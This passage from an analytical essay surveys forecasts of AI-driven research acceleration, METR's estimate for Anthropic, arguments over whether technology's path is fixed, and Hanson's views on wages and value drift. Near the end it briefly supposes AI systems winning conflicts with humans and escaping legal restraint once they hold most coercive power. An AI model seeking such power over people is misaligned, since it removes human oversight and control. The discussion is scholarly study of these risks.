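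Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when the loop would be strong enough. They start from algorithmic efficiency, which is high when developers need little computing power to train a model to a given level of ability. Greater efficiency has two effects on the search for further improvements. It affects the search directly, usually by making improvements harder to find, because researchers have already used the easy ideas. It also makes AI more capable, and more capable AI helps with the search. Acceleration sustains itself, without any extra researchers or chips, if

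a + (b × c) > 1.

Each letter is a percentage response to a 1 percent change:

- a is the direct effect of efficiency on the amount of new improvement that researchers find;
- b is the effect of AI's capability on that amount;
- c is the effect of efficiency on AI's capability.

The total has to exceed 1 because growth is a proportion. When efficiency is 1 percent higher, researchers must find 1 percent more improvement to keep the growth rate the same.

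Suppose a is 0.4, b is 1 and c is 0.5. The total is 0.9, so each round of progress is slower than the last and the acceleration eventually stops. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and b rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and progress speeds up by itself. A modest change in one link can therefore determine whether progress slows down or keeps accelerating, which is part of why informed people disagree so much about which will happen.

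Fully automating the research would not guarantee an explosion. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set one off, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that this doesn't follow if good ideas become scarce quickly enough. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *a* has been well below 1, and companies have kept progress steady only by doing more and more research.

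Shortages of chips, research judgment or training data could also weaken the loop. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and AI may be good at writing code but poor at judging which experiments are worth running.

Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help with some parts of the work much more than others, and that progress will then come in "growth spurts". If training a model takes two steps that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI cuts the second step to 5 units, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Even if the second step needed no computing power, the total would still be 50. Progress would surge and then stall until AI could improve the first step as well.

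Another loop can ease the shortages that hold back the first one, though it works more slowly. A company with better AI earns more, buys more chips and uses them to train better AI.

Using figures available by September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the loop's strength. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. Historically, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For progress to sustain that pace by itself, those seven points would have to nearly triple research effort, which means each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. They estimated that each point had actually raised it by 9 percent since coding agents appeared, so seven points would less than double research effort. They concluded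 that the loop was still too weak to sustain itself but was getting stronger.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided evidence from inside a leading company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

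METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

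METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause it. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers at Anthropic saw early signs that this might change soon.

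In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### An explosion or a spurt

METR's doubling shows that AI progress at one company has sped up. The speed-up could be a brief spurt or the start of an explosion, depending on whether the next doubling comes more easily than this one.

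The case for an explosion rests on how much AI must already be helping researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates this by working backwards from METR's figure. (She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Progress comes from both better algorithms and training compute, so if compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better algorithms in turn depend on both researchers' labour and experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour must have increased by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Because the easy ideas have also been running out faster, Cotra puts the increase in labour at roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

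She compares this to researchers who live through ten days for every day that passes outside. She writes that if such gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), takes a similar view and stresses that METR saw no clear bottleneck ahead. The finding surprised him less than the number of people who had not expected it.

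In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers METR's results strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Some economists had argued that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop extra labour from helping much. Davidson believes a doubled pace of progress rules out the strongest form of that view, because labour had surged while compute had not. The shortage could still limit progress later, and he thinks an explosion "could go either way".

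Tadepalli (2026) disputes the assumption about compute in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but companies also use computing power to test ideas. A company whose researchers suddenly had many more ideas would have good reason to buy more. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if research compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if research compute also doubles. Allowing for this, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

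Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, so his figure is no more certain than METR's. But if he is right, Davidson's argument against the bottleneck is much weaker, because Anthropic would have doubled its pace partly by buying more compute. It could keep doing that only as long as it could get enough money, chips and electricity.

Ord thinks an explosion is unlikely but credible. In July 2026, before METR's assessment, he told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that the likelihood depends largely on what kind of work drives AI progress. Growth could be explosive if progress comes mainly from many small adjustments, each tested and kept if it helps, but automation may help less if progress needs rare new ideas. He could not rule out transformative AI within nine months, but his median date for it was 2038.

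Ord also expects a delay between intelligence and competence. A new superintelligence might resemble a brilliant graduate with no experience, whom nobody would put in charge of Apple. Learning to do senior jobs could take it from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. This fits Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow abilities, which speed up AI research, and the broad abilities that the rest of the economy needs. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, so it is better evidence about narrow abilities than about broad ones.

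An explosion looks like a serious possibility that the public evidence cannot yet confirm or exclude. Cunningham and colleagues made the 9 percent estimate before METR's findings, and it was rising at the time. METR's strongest evidence remains secret, and the public figures cover only one year at one company.

### Why a temporary acceleration could still matter

Ord and Davidson both think a speed-up can be dangerous without becoming an explosion, so for many purposes the dispute matters less than it seems. Davidson expects automating AI research to make progress two to three times faster, even if it never accelerated further, and says "we can't handle that."

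A spurt of this kind might change only when AI systems arrive, not which ones people eventually build. For example, a system that would have arrived in 2036 might arrive in 2030. The outcome may still be different, because safety research, legislation and international agreements move at their own pace. In the invented example above, doubling AI's speed eventually puts the law eight years behind instead of four, past the point at which regulation stops working. The lag grows gradually, so if the spurt ended after a few months, lawmakers could still catch up. At the rates in that example, the lag would pass the breaking point in a little under three years.

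How long a spurt lasts may therefore matter as much as how fast it gets. What else speeds up with it matters too. If AI also made regulators and safety researchers twice as fast, the lag would stay at four years, and the same future would arrive sooner.

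## Is the path of technology already fixed?

Faster AI research matters less if the technology it produces was always going to arrive. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that it was. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all paid work, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. They stand to gain if readers agree, but their argument may still be right.

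They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these only delay the water. The argument has five steps:

1. Inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope before learning to grind lenses.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon makes the invention, and often several people do so independently.
3. Societies that have never met arrive at the same basic technologies.
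4. A ban can hold back a technology that has good substitutes, but it fails when the technology gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage.
5. AI that fully replaces human workers would give such an advantage. Somebody will therefore build it, and it will take over virtually all jobs. People can only choose whether this happens sooner or later.

They illustrate the last step with the example of cleaning rooms. A worker with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. Any company or country that insisted on keeping the worker would fall behind.

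### Prerequisites and simultaneous invention

It is true that inventions have prerequisites, but this leaves a lot open. Suppose that invention A has to come before B, and C before D. Four inventions could arrive in 24 different orders, of which the prerequisites rule out 18 and leave 6. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, gives the example of weapons, since nobody has to make bigger arrows before making bigger shields. (Drago's own start-up builds AI to work for individual users, so he also has a commercial interest.)

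The evidence for the second step is a series of near-simultaneous inventions. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each filed papers for a telephone. Bell's was the fifth filing of the day and Gray's the thirty-ninth. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented light bulbs in 1880, according to (Roughly) Daily (2025). The sociologist Robert Merton thought that discoveries were normally made independently by more than one person, and that those made only once needed explaining.

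Famous examples of simultaneous discovery can't show how common it is. *How common is independent discovery?* points out that even a list of nearly 150 cases proves only that it is possible, because nobody drew the list from a full survey of ideas. The count could also be too low, because once everyone has heard of an invention like the telephone, nobody can invent it independently. Some inventions with a single inventor may have had a second person only a few months from inventing the same thing.

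Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, pictured inventions as apples on a tree. If 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random, two or more people will touch about 264 of them, or 42 percent of all the apples touched. About 368 apples will remain untouched. So simultaneous invention can be common even while people miss many inventions within their reach. They may find those on a later try, which makes the model a better fit for the claim that inventions arrive eventually than for the claim that they arrive promptly.

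Simultaneous invention shows that an invention did not depend on one person. Without Hall, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But Hall and Héroult both lived in industrial countries with electric generators, patent laws and manufacturers eager for a light metal. Their success is weak evidence of what would have happened in a society without these things, or in one that decided against aluminium.

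Barnett and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022. Drago replies that people made AI arrive early. Google could have kept the design behind today's language models secret but published it, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return.

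Allan Dafoe, who studied this subject as an academic before joining the AI company Google DeepMind, thinks the possible dates for the breakthrough in neural networks, the kind of AI now in use, were fairly close together. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the main ideas behind neural networks came long before computers were cheap enough to use them. If the ideas had come late instead, computing would have been so cheap by then that almost any doctoral student could have stumbled on them. If he is right, donors and publications could have moved the breakthrough by some years, but probably not by a century.

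### What isolated societies invented

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated fields, cities with street grids, money, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which any society will find.

The wheel is an awkward case for the view that technology's path is fixed. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts, but Drago objects that people could have pushed the carts, and that the Incas loaded goods onto llamas but didn't hitch them to anything. His objection isn't decisive, because carts may have been little use on steep or muddy ground. Europeans had used wheels for thousands of years, yet they seem to have made little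 use of the wheelbarrow before the Middle Ages. Whatever the reason, an invention that looks obviously useful can go unused for centuries.

How much societies converge also depends on which inventions we count. Farming began independently in several places, while the phonetic alphabet, as Ord noted, arose once. The Spanish and the Aztecs met different fates despite what their societies had in common. The Spanish had steel, guns and ocean-going ships, which the Aztecs lacked, and the Aztec capital fell to Cortés and his local allies two years after he arrived.

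### Four cases of restraint

The fourth step, about bans, matters most for AI. The essay's historical examples are all bans or restrictions that failed. Britain banned the export of industrial machines in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. The American government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within about five years. The record for four other technologies is more mixed.

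| Technology | What people held back | For how long | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The United States started almost no new reactors; Germany closed all of its own | From the late 1970s to 2013 in the United States; since 2023 in Germany | Coal and gas, later wind and solar |
| Nuclear weapons | Most countries that considered building them stopped; nobody has used them in war again | Since 1945 for use in war; decades for most abandoned programmes | Partly, the protection of a nuclear-armed ally |
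| Human cloning | Nobody is known to have cloned a baby | Since the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1996 | Fertility treatment, for most people who want a child |
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists paused some experiments that combined genes from different organisms | From 1974 until 1975 or 1976 | None |

Recombinant DNA fits the essay's argument best. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments in case one created a dangerous microbe. The following year, at a meeting in Asilomar, California, they agreed to resume most of the work with precautions, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. American authorities issued rules in 1976 and later relaxed them. By 1982 companies were selling insulin made with the technique. No other technique could do the same job. The pause was short, though it changed how scientists worked.

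Nuclear power also fits the argument of Barnett and colleagues, who allow for restraint when a substitute exists. But it shows how much a society can still decide. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear reactors and Germany gets none, although they are neighbours with similar wealth and access to the same science. The choice had serious consequences, because coal smoke kills people and burning coal heats the planet.

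Barnett and colleagues regard nuclear weapons as the true test, because no conventional weapon comes close to their power. Several countries did build them despite efforts to stop their spread. But the legal scholar Matthijs Maas reports in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that of some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most ended without a lasting arsenal. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine have it today. Many of the others could rely on American protection instead, but Sweden gave up its programme without a formal alliance, and South Africa dismantled six finished bombs. Restraint did much better at limiting who owned nuclear weapons and whether anyone used them than at preventing their invention.

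Cloning is weaker evidence, because few people want it badly enough to test whether a ban would hold. Barnett and colleagues accept that it looks like a real counterexample, but reasonably point out that a country that cloned its best scientists would have to wait decades for any benefit.

Maas gives many more examples. For centuries nobody pursued mechanised sawmills in England, because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Maas argues that we underestimate restraint because weapons that were never built are much less well known than those that were.

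But many abandoned technologies were not very attractive. A bomb that size would have been hard to use against anyone without harming oneself, so giving it up took little self-denial. Maas replies that fear of accidents, treaty commitments and public pressure sometimes mattered too. He doubts, though, that AI would be easy to restrain. Restraint was easier in the past when a technology took a long time to build, earned nothing during development and had a single institution in charge of it. AI is profitable at every stage, and many companies are developing it.

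### Delay or prevention

Barnett and colleagues can describe any successful restraint as a delay that has not ended yet. Drago objects that this makes their theory impossible to refute, because they can say that a technology was inevitable if it arrives, and that it was not useful enough or is still on its way if it doesn't.

A fair test would judge a technology's advantage before anyone knows whether people will build it. The best evidence of prevention would be a technology that is feasible, cheap and quickly profitable, has no substitute, and still goes unbuilt for generations even though rival countries know all this. Signs of delay would include secret programmes, falling costs and laws that weaken whenever one country abandons them. None of the four cases clearly passes the test for prevention. This supports the essay's argument, though few technologies would qualify for the test.

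Thirty years without a cloned baby is weaker evidence than it seems that the ban on human cloning will last. If there were a 10 percent chance each year that somebody would clone a baby, the chance of going 30 years without a clone would be 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 percent, so a yearly chance that high now looks unlikely. But at 2 percent a year, the chance of going 30 years without one would be 55 percent. The record so far is therefore consistent with both a ban that will hold forever and one that would last 50 years on average.

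Delaying a technology can also prevent it if a substitute arrives in the meantime. The United States spent years trying to build nuclear-powered bombers and cancelled the project in 1961. By then missiles could do much of the same work, and nobody has needed such a bomber since. The United States also cancelled a nuclear-powered cruise missile in 1964, but Russia has since tested one.

### Accidents, individuals and the pull of competition

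Another reply to the essay is that a few people and events have an enormous influence on history. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. If he had, and his superiors had retaliated, technological progress might have stopped for a very long time. (They might also have doubted the report, so it is hard to say how close the world came.)

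Such cases rule out strict inevitability. It is less clear that smaller accidents make the future of technology hard to predict. If every accident sends history in a new direction, the effects add up and societies drift further apart. But if something pulls societies back towards the same course, the effects of most accidents fade. Dafoe mentions Germany and Japan, whose economies were in ruins in 1945 but returned to roughly their prewar growth path within about a decade.

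Dafoe thinks military and economic competition provides this pull. He is answering critics of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own path and shapes society as it goes. They used to say that a new technology merely opens a door, and he replies that competition "forces us through". As in Schmachtenberger's example of the plough, groups that refuse a useful technology lose out to those that adopt it. This can happen even if nobody wants the result, and most people may never notice the pressure, because governments and companies usually adapt before they are invaded or go bankrupt.

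Scholars may disagree so much about whether technology's path is fixed because they study different timescales. Those who study how engineers designed a particular bicycle or aeroplane find people arguing, changing their minds and pursuing dead ends. Those who study technology over centuries find that weapons, buildings and transport keep becoming more capable, whatever individuals want. Dafoe believes both groups are right about what they study. Engineers do make choices, but competition later determines which of those choices spread.

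His main example is Japan. Its rulers turned away from firearms in the seventeenth century and kept most foreigners out for over 200 years. Historians dispute how completely the Japanese gave up guns, but they certainly fell far behind Europe in making them. The sea protected Japan's choice until steamships made crossing it much easier. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and modern cannon and demanded that Japan open to trade. Within about 15 years the old government had fallen, and its successors set out to learn everything they could about Western industry.

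The example also suggests that competition constrains a country less when its rivals are far away or friendly, and when refusing a technology leaves it only slightly worse off. Suppose two countries start equally rich, and one adopts a technology that raises its growth from 2 percent a year to 5. After 50 years it is more than four times as rich as the other. If the technology raised growth only to 2.2 percent, the gap would be about 10 percent, and the country that refused could tolerate that for generations. Dafoe adds that military competition has weakened in the modern era, though governments still respond to claims about national security.

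AI looks much more like the first kind of technology than the second. A country that refused AI on its own would probably give in before long. But the essay also claims that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies whatever choices people make, and its evidence is mostly that no single inventor, company or country is indispensable. If ten companies were building a system and one stopped, the other nine could still finish it, but if all ten agreed to stop, nobody would. Competition makes such an agreement hard to reach and keep, and with AI it may well be too hard. That is a political judgement about particular governments and companies, though, which cannot be made from the history of the telephone.

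### Another kind of AI

Drago thinks people can influence which technologies arrive first and what form they take, though he doesn't argue for stopping AI. His model is renewable energy. Solar power was once far too expensive to compete with coal. Governments subsidised it anyway, manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply as they made more of them, and solar can now compete on cost. Even if cheap solar power would have come eventually, as a determinist could argue, its earlier arrival leaves the planet cooler than it would otherwise have been.

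He wants developers to do the same for AI that helps people work rather than replaces them. Some of it would be narrow, like the protein-folding system AlphaFold, and some would learn from one person and act only for them. Such tools could improve quickly because they have so many potential customers. But the time for this is limited, because people who have already lost their jobs can't pay much for tools to help them keep up.

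Barnett and colleagues agree that assistants are more useful at first, but expect full replacements to displace them once AI is good enough. When Drago wrote in late 2025, agents still struggled with simple jobs. They have improved a great deal since, so his window now looks shorter. He concedes that he cannot guarantee success. His proposal is more convincing as a way to change the next decade or two than as a way to keep human labour competitive forever.

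One of his objections is mistaken. He says that if full automation is inevitable, its supporters have no need to recruit anyone, but a person can consistently believe that something will happen anyway and work to make it happen sooner. Barnett and colleagues say openly that they are doing both, because they expect automation to bring medical cures and great wealth.

### How people predict the inevitable

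*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces such predictions back more than a century. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed how quickly coal output was doubling and proposed a general law of acceleration. He later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge declared that a technological singularity was coming, although he could not say how.

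They distinguish writers who call an AI transformation inevitable from those, like Bostrom, who call it likely. Calling it inevitable requires certainty about at least three things: that machines can be truly intelligent, that patterns from the distant past will continue, and that technology will go on improving exponentially. AI's progress since they wrote has made the first much easier to accept. It supports the other two less, because a few years of rapid progress don't show what will happen over the following fifty.

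The third assumption is hard to check because exponential growth and growth that will level off look the same at first. The standard curve for growth with a ceiling is

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the date when growth reaches half the ceiling. Compare this S-curve with an exponential that matches its early growth. When x is at 1 percent of its ceiling, the S-curve is only 1 percent below the exponential, and at 10 percent it is 10 percent below. Real data are usually too noisy to show the difference until growth is well advanced.

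Sceptics have the same difficulty in reverse, because they can set the ceiling for a trend too low. The physicist Theodore Modis, who fits S-curves to all sorts of trends, estimated in 2005 that internet use would level off at around 72 percent of people. It has since passed 90 percent in the United States. The futurist Ray Kurzweil avoids the problem of ceilings by assuming that a new technology will take over whenever an old one levels off. This has often happened in computing, but that does not guarantee it will happen again.

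Surveys of experts do not necessarily provide independent evidence. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's reasoning and used surveys of researchers instead. But Fisher and Severini note that about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who conducted the surveys. Those who attend such conferences and answer the surveys are probably more likely than other researchers to expect advanced AI.

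### When a prediction helps itself come true

Predictions about technology also affect the people who build it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a company would lose 10 billion dollars if a rival completed a powerful system first, and that it could avoid this loss by spending 4 billion on a race. The race is worth the money if the company thinks the rival has more than a 40 percent chance of succeeding, so a forecast that raises its estimate from 30 to 50 percent would lead it to join. The rival sees the new spending, raises its own estimate and spends more too, which gives both companies better evidence that the system is coming.

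Vinge recognised this pressure in 1993, when he added competition to his reasons for expecting superintelligence. Fisher and Severini conclude that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Its arrival would then depend on what people did, just as the recovery of Chrysippus's patient depended on calling the doctor.

The same belief can weaken opposition. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) contrasts scholars, who mostly think that societies shape their technologies, with American public figures, nearly all of whom speak of AI as partly out of control. People who see it that way may ask only for guardrails and never discuss what they want AI to be for. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars have long recognised an antidemocratic slant in technological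 determinism. Voters who think a technology is unavoidable have little reason to debate whether they want it.

None of this makes the prediction false, but believing it does not always help it come true. If people expect AI to take their jobs, they may elect a government that restricts it, as in Jedlička's social singularity. Nobody has measured whether this backlash or the race between AI companies has the larger effect, but for now it is probably the race, given how much these companies spend to avoid coming second.

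### The same inventions in different societies

*Water Above the Ocean* is a reply by a writer who accepts a good deal of technological determinism. The writer believes, for example, that growing rice encourages cooperation because farmers have to share irrigation, while wheat suits separate family farms. Accepting determinism makes the writer more worried about AI because, much as Kulveit and colleagues argue, governments may no longer need their citizens' work.

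The writer's first objection to the stream analogy is that a strong tendency can take several generations to prevail. Water tends to run downhill, but a great deal of it sits in lakes and glaciers high above the sea, some of it for over a million years. Similarly, the Amish still live without much modern technology, and Thailand still has a king whom it is a crime to insult.

The second objection is that how a change happens matters even when the outcome is fixed. Britain was probably going to lose its empire whatever anyone did. But Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence came with a partition that displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. India still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours. The writer doesn't want to halt AI, because delay would mean deaths that new medicines and self-driving cars could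 prevent, but argues that going faster leaves less time to prepare and so increases every risk of the transition.

Movable type had different effects in China and Europe. Chinese printers had it centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but Chinese needs thousands of characters, and carving whole pages into wood often remained more practical. In Europe, with its small alphabet, movable type came into wide use within decades and helped spread the Protestant Reformation. To predict these effects, someone would have had to know about the scripts as well as foresee the invention.

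Barnett himself has treated the social result of automation as open. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett estimated a two-in-three chance that wages would fall below subsistence within a century, and said that people might live well on investments and welfare or might lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution. The same machines could lead to either future, depending on who owns them and whether governments share the proceeds. The essay's evidence about telephones and aluminium is irrelevant to both of those conditions.

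The date of an invention, which is the one thing the essay leaves open, can affect who gains from it. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's team in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and split some of its atoms without realising it. Chemists in Berlin found the evidence for nuclear fission only in December 1938, nine months before the Second World War began. If Fermi had understood his results, every major government, including Hitler's, could have had more than four extra years of peacetime to work on a bomb. Somebody would probably still have built one, but it might not have been the United States.

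## Would the same outcomes arrive without AI?

Suppose that, contrary to Barnett and colleagues, people manage to prevent forever any AI that might take control. Hanson proposes this thought experiment in *To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI* as a way to appreciate a future with AI. If wages would still collapse and values would still change beyond recognition in that world, AI affects only when these changes happen.

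### Old worries with an earlier date

In a mid-2020s Overcoming Bias post on AI as acceleration, Hanson traces seven complaints about AI to problems that predate it. Teachers who can no longer trust a well-written essay, for example, face an old problem, because people have always had to replace measures of quality that became easy to fake. In a later note, he adds that if he is right, there is less point in thinking about AI in particular.

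His two gravest examples concern wages and descendants.

### Wages when workers are easy to copy

Income per person grows at roughly the growth rate of output minus that of population. If output grows by 3 percent a year and population by 1 percent, income per person grows by about 2 percent and doubles in 35 years. Hanson says people have become richer over the past thousand years because they have greatly increased how fast they can grow wealth but not how fast they can grow their numbers. He expects this to end once somebody finds a way to increase the population much faster. Wages would then return to subsistence, just enough to keep a worker alive.

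AI could bring wages down sooner because software can be copied quickly. Suppose an AI system costs 2 dollars an hour to run, a human needs at least 5 dollars an hour to live, and a job that either could do pays 20 dollars an hour. Companies will add copies as long as each earns more than it costs, so pay for the job falls towards 2 dollars. Hanson accepts that wages would fall well below what humans need, and thinks people should want insurance against suddenly losing their jobs.

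In principle, wages could also fall to subsistence without AI. If artificial wombs and paid carers made each generation four times as large as the last, and a generation took 20 years, the population would grow by about 7 percent a year, faster than the world economy grows now. But someone would have to want that many children, and birth rates have fallen almost everywhere as people have grown richer. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s. Hanson could reply that groups with large families will eventually outnumber the rest, but that would take many generations, during which laws and customs could change.

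The two routes also lead to different outcomes. In an economy that runs on human labour, wages cannot stay below 5 dollars for long, because workers who cannot live on their pay die or have fewer children, and employers then have to compete for those who remain. Workers in this economy are poor, but employers still need them. With AI, wages can stay at 2 dollars indefinitely. People then cannot live by working, although those who own shares or receive public support might be very rich. By the definitions used so far, AI would have redirected wages as well as speeding up their fall.

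Hanson narrows this gap by including "ems", emulations of human brains that run on computers. But an em is also software that replaces workers, so a future full of ems is not much of a guide to what would happen without AI.

### Descendants who outgrow their ancestors

In Hanson's account of history, younger generations have always become more capable than their living ancestors, adopted new values even when those ancestors disapproved, and eventually won most conflicts with them. Their ancestors made great sacrifices for them anyway. He counts AIs as descendants because people make them and they inherit many human features, and he expects them to behave the same way. Preventing this would require ancestors to have more power over their descendants than any generation has had.

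Hanson had given a fuller version of the argument in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. It has three premises:

1. Human culture is very malleable, as anthropologists have shown in detail.
2. Over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at rates that roughly follow technological and economic change.
3. Technological and economic change will become more than 50 times faster within the next century or so.

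He concludes that our descendants will probably soon have very different values even if nobody builds AI, and that some of us may live to come into conflict with them. If culture changed 50 times faster than it does now, someone who lived for 80 years would see as much change as 4,000 years would bring at today's rate.

The third premise is the weakest. The world economy grows by about 3 percent a year, so it doubles in about 23 years. Growth 50 times faster would double it in less than six months. Hanson's evidence is that farming and then industry each made growth many times faster. But those are only two jumps, and it is hard to see what would cause another if every worker and inventor is a human who takes two decades to grow up. The most plausible cause is AI, but the argument was supposed to work without relying on AI.

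Hanson sometimes describes a future without AI as a different future, rather than the same one delayed. He believes culture outside work has been drifting in directions that weaken societies, and he has written that he is a bit more optimistic about solving this if human-level AI or ems arrive before our current civilisation falls. If he is right, AI could affect whether a civilisation survives, as well as how soon changes happen.

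### Whether human descendants would have more in common with us

AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum) agrees with Hanson that people have never controlled their future. Ten thousand years ago, nobody decided that farming would gradually replace hunting and gathering, or that slavery, disease and stricter hierarchies would spread. He argues that no generation can really choose what comes next as long as groups compete strongly or customs drift at random.

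He therefore finds it unclear what people mean when they worry about "losing control of our future" to AI, and he suggests more precise worries: even the most powerful humans might have unusually little influence over their own lives, future people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world, or humanity might miss a rare opportunity to coordinate and choose its future for the first time. All of these could happen even if AI systems did roughly what their users intended. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear energy, failed because of politics, not the bomb's design.

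But Garfinkel disagrees with Hanson about values. Hanson expects machines to outcompete humans for jobs but doesn't see why this would make value drift much worse. He argues that human culture can already support a very wide range of values, and that early AIs will take on roles close to those humans have held. Garfinkel replies that human biology strongly favours certain values and that AI systems need not share this bias. He thinks the AI revolution could turn out much worse by our standards than the spread of farming did by the standards of hunter-gatherers.

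Biology seems to make future humans more likely than AI systems to share our values. People in very different cultures love their children, make friends and dislike pain, and future humans would probably do the same after centuries of cultural change. Language models are not random minds either, since they learn from human writing, but they learn descriptions of these feelings without having the bodies and childhoods that produce them. It is unclear how much that difference matters.

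In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) divides Hanson's case into the claim that AIs will be more like us than people fear and the claim that future humans will be less like us than people assume. He thinks Hanson does not argue enough for the first. Companies will train AIs to fit into a human economy, but a worker can fit into an economy without sharing the values of the people in it. Hanson also expects laws and incentives to restrain AIs as they restrain people, but Carlsmith doubts they still would once AIs held most of the power to use force.

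Carlsmith takes the second claim more seriously but draws a different conclusion from it. If human values would drift until the future was worthless by our standards, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to influence those values. The danger of such drift does not make the danger from AI acceptable.

A natural reply is that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix our values for us. Carlsmith considers this a poor test, because nearly everyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values. Even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that nobody had stopped them from acquiring that goal. He would ask instead whether the Greeks themselves would be glad of the changes if they understood them and thought them over. Perhaps somebody could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong. But Hanson denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed, so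 he cannot use this defence of past changes.

Even so, Carlsmith is uneasy about steering what future people will value. In his next essay, he calls some of Hanson's critique "uncompelling and implausible" but says it points at "a real discomfort".

### What a slower pace allows

A slow change can still happen without people's consent. Farming took thousands of years to spread, and Garfinkel argues that nobody chose it. But slow change gives people time to notice harm and try to correct it.

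In eighteenth-century Japan, for example, parents in many eastern villages thought it acceptable to kill some of their newborns. The historian Fabian Drixler estimates in his book *Mabiki* that perhaps one life in three ended this way. Officials who worried about shrinking populations began to register pregnancies and pay poor families to raise their children. By 1850 a typical couple in the region was raising four or five children. One reviewer thinks that many of the missing children had been aborted rather than killed after birth, but accepts that births later rose. The campaign took several generations, so officials had plenty of time to see which measures worked.

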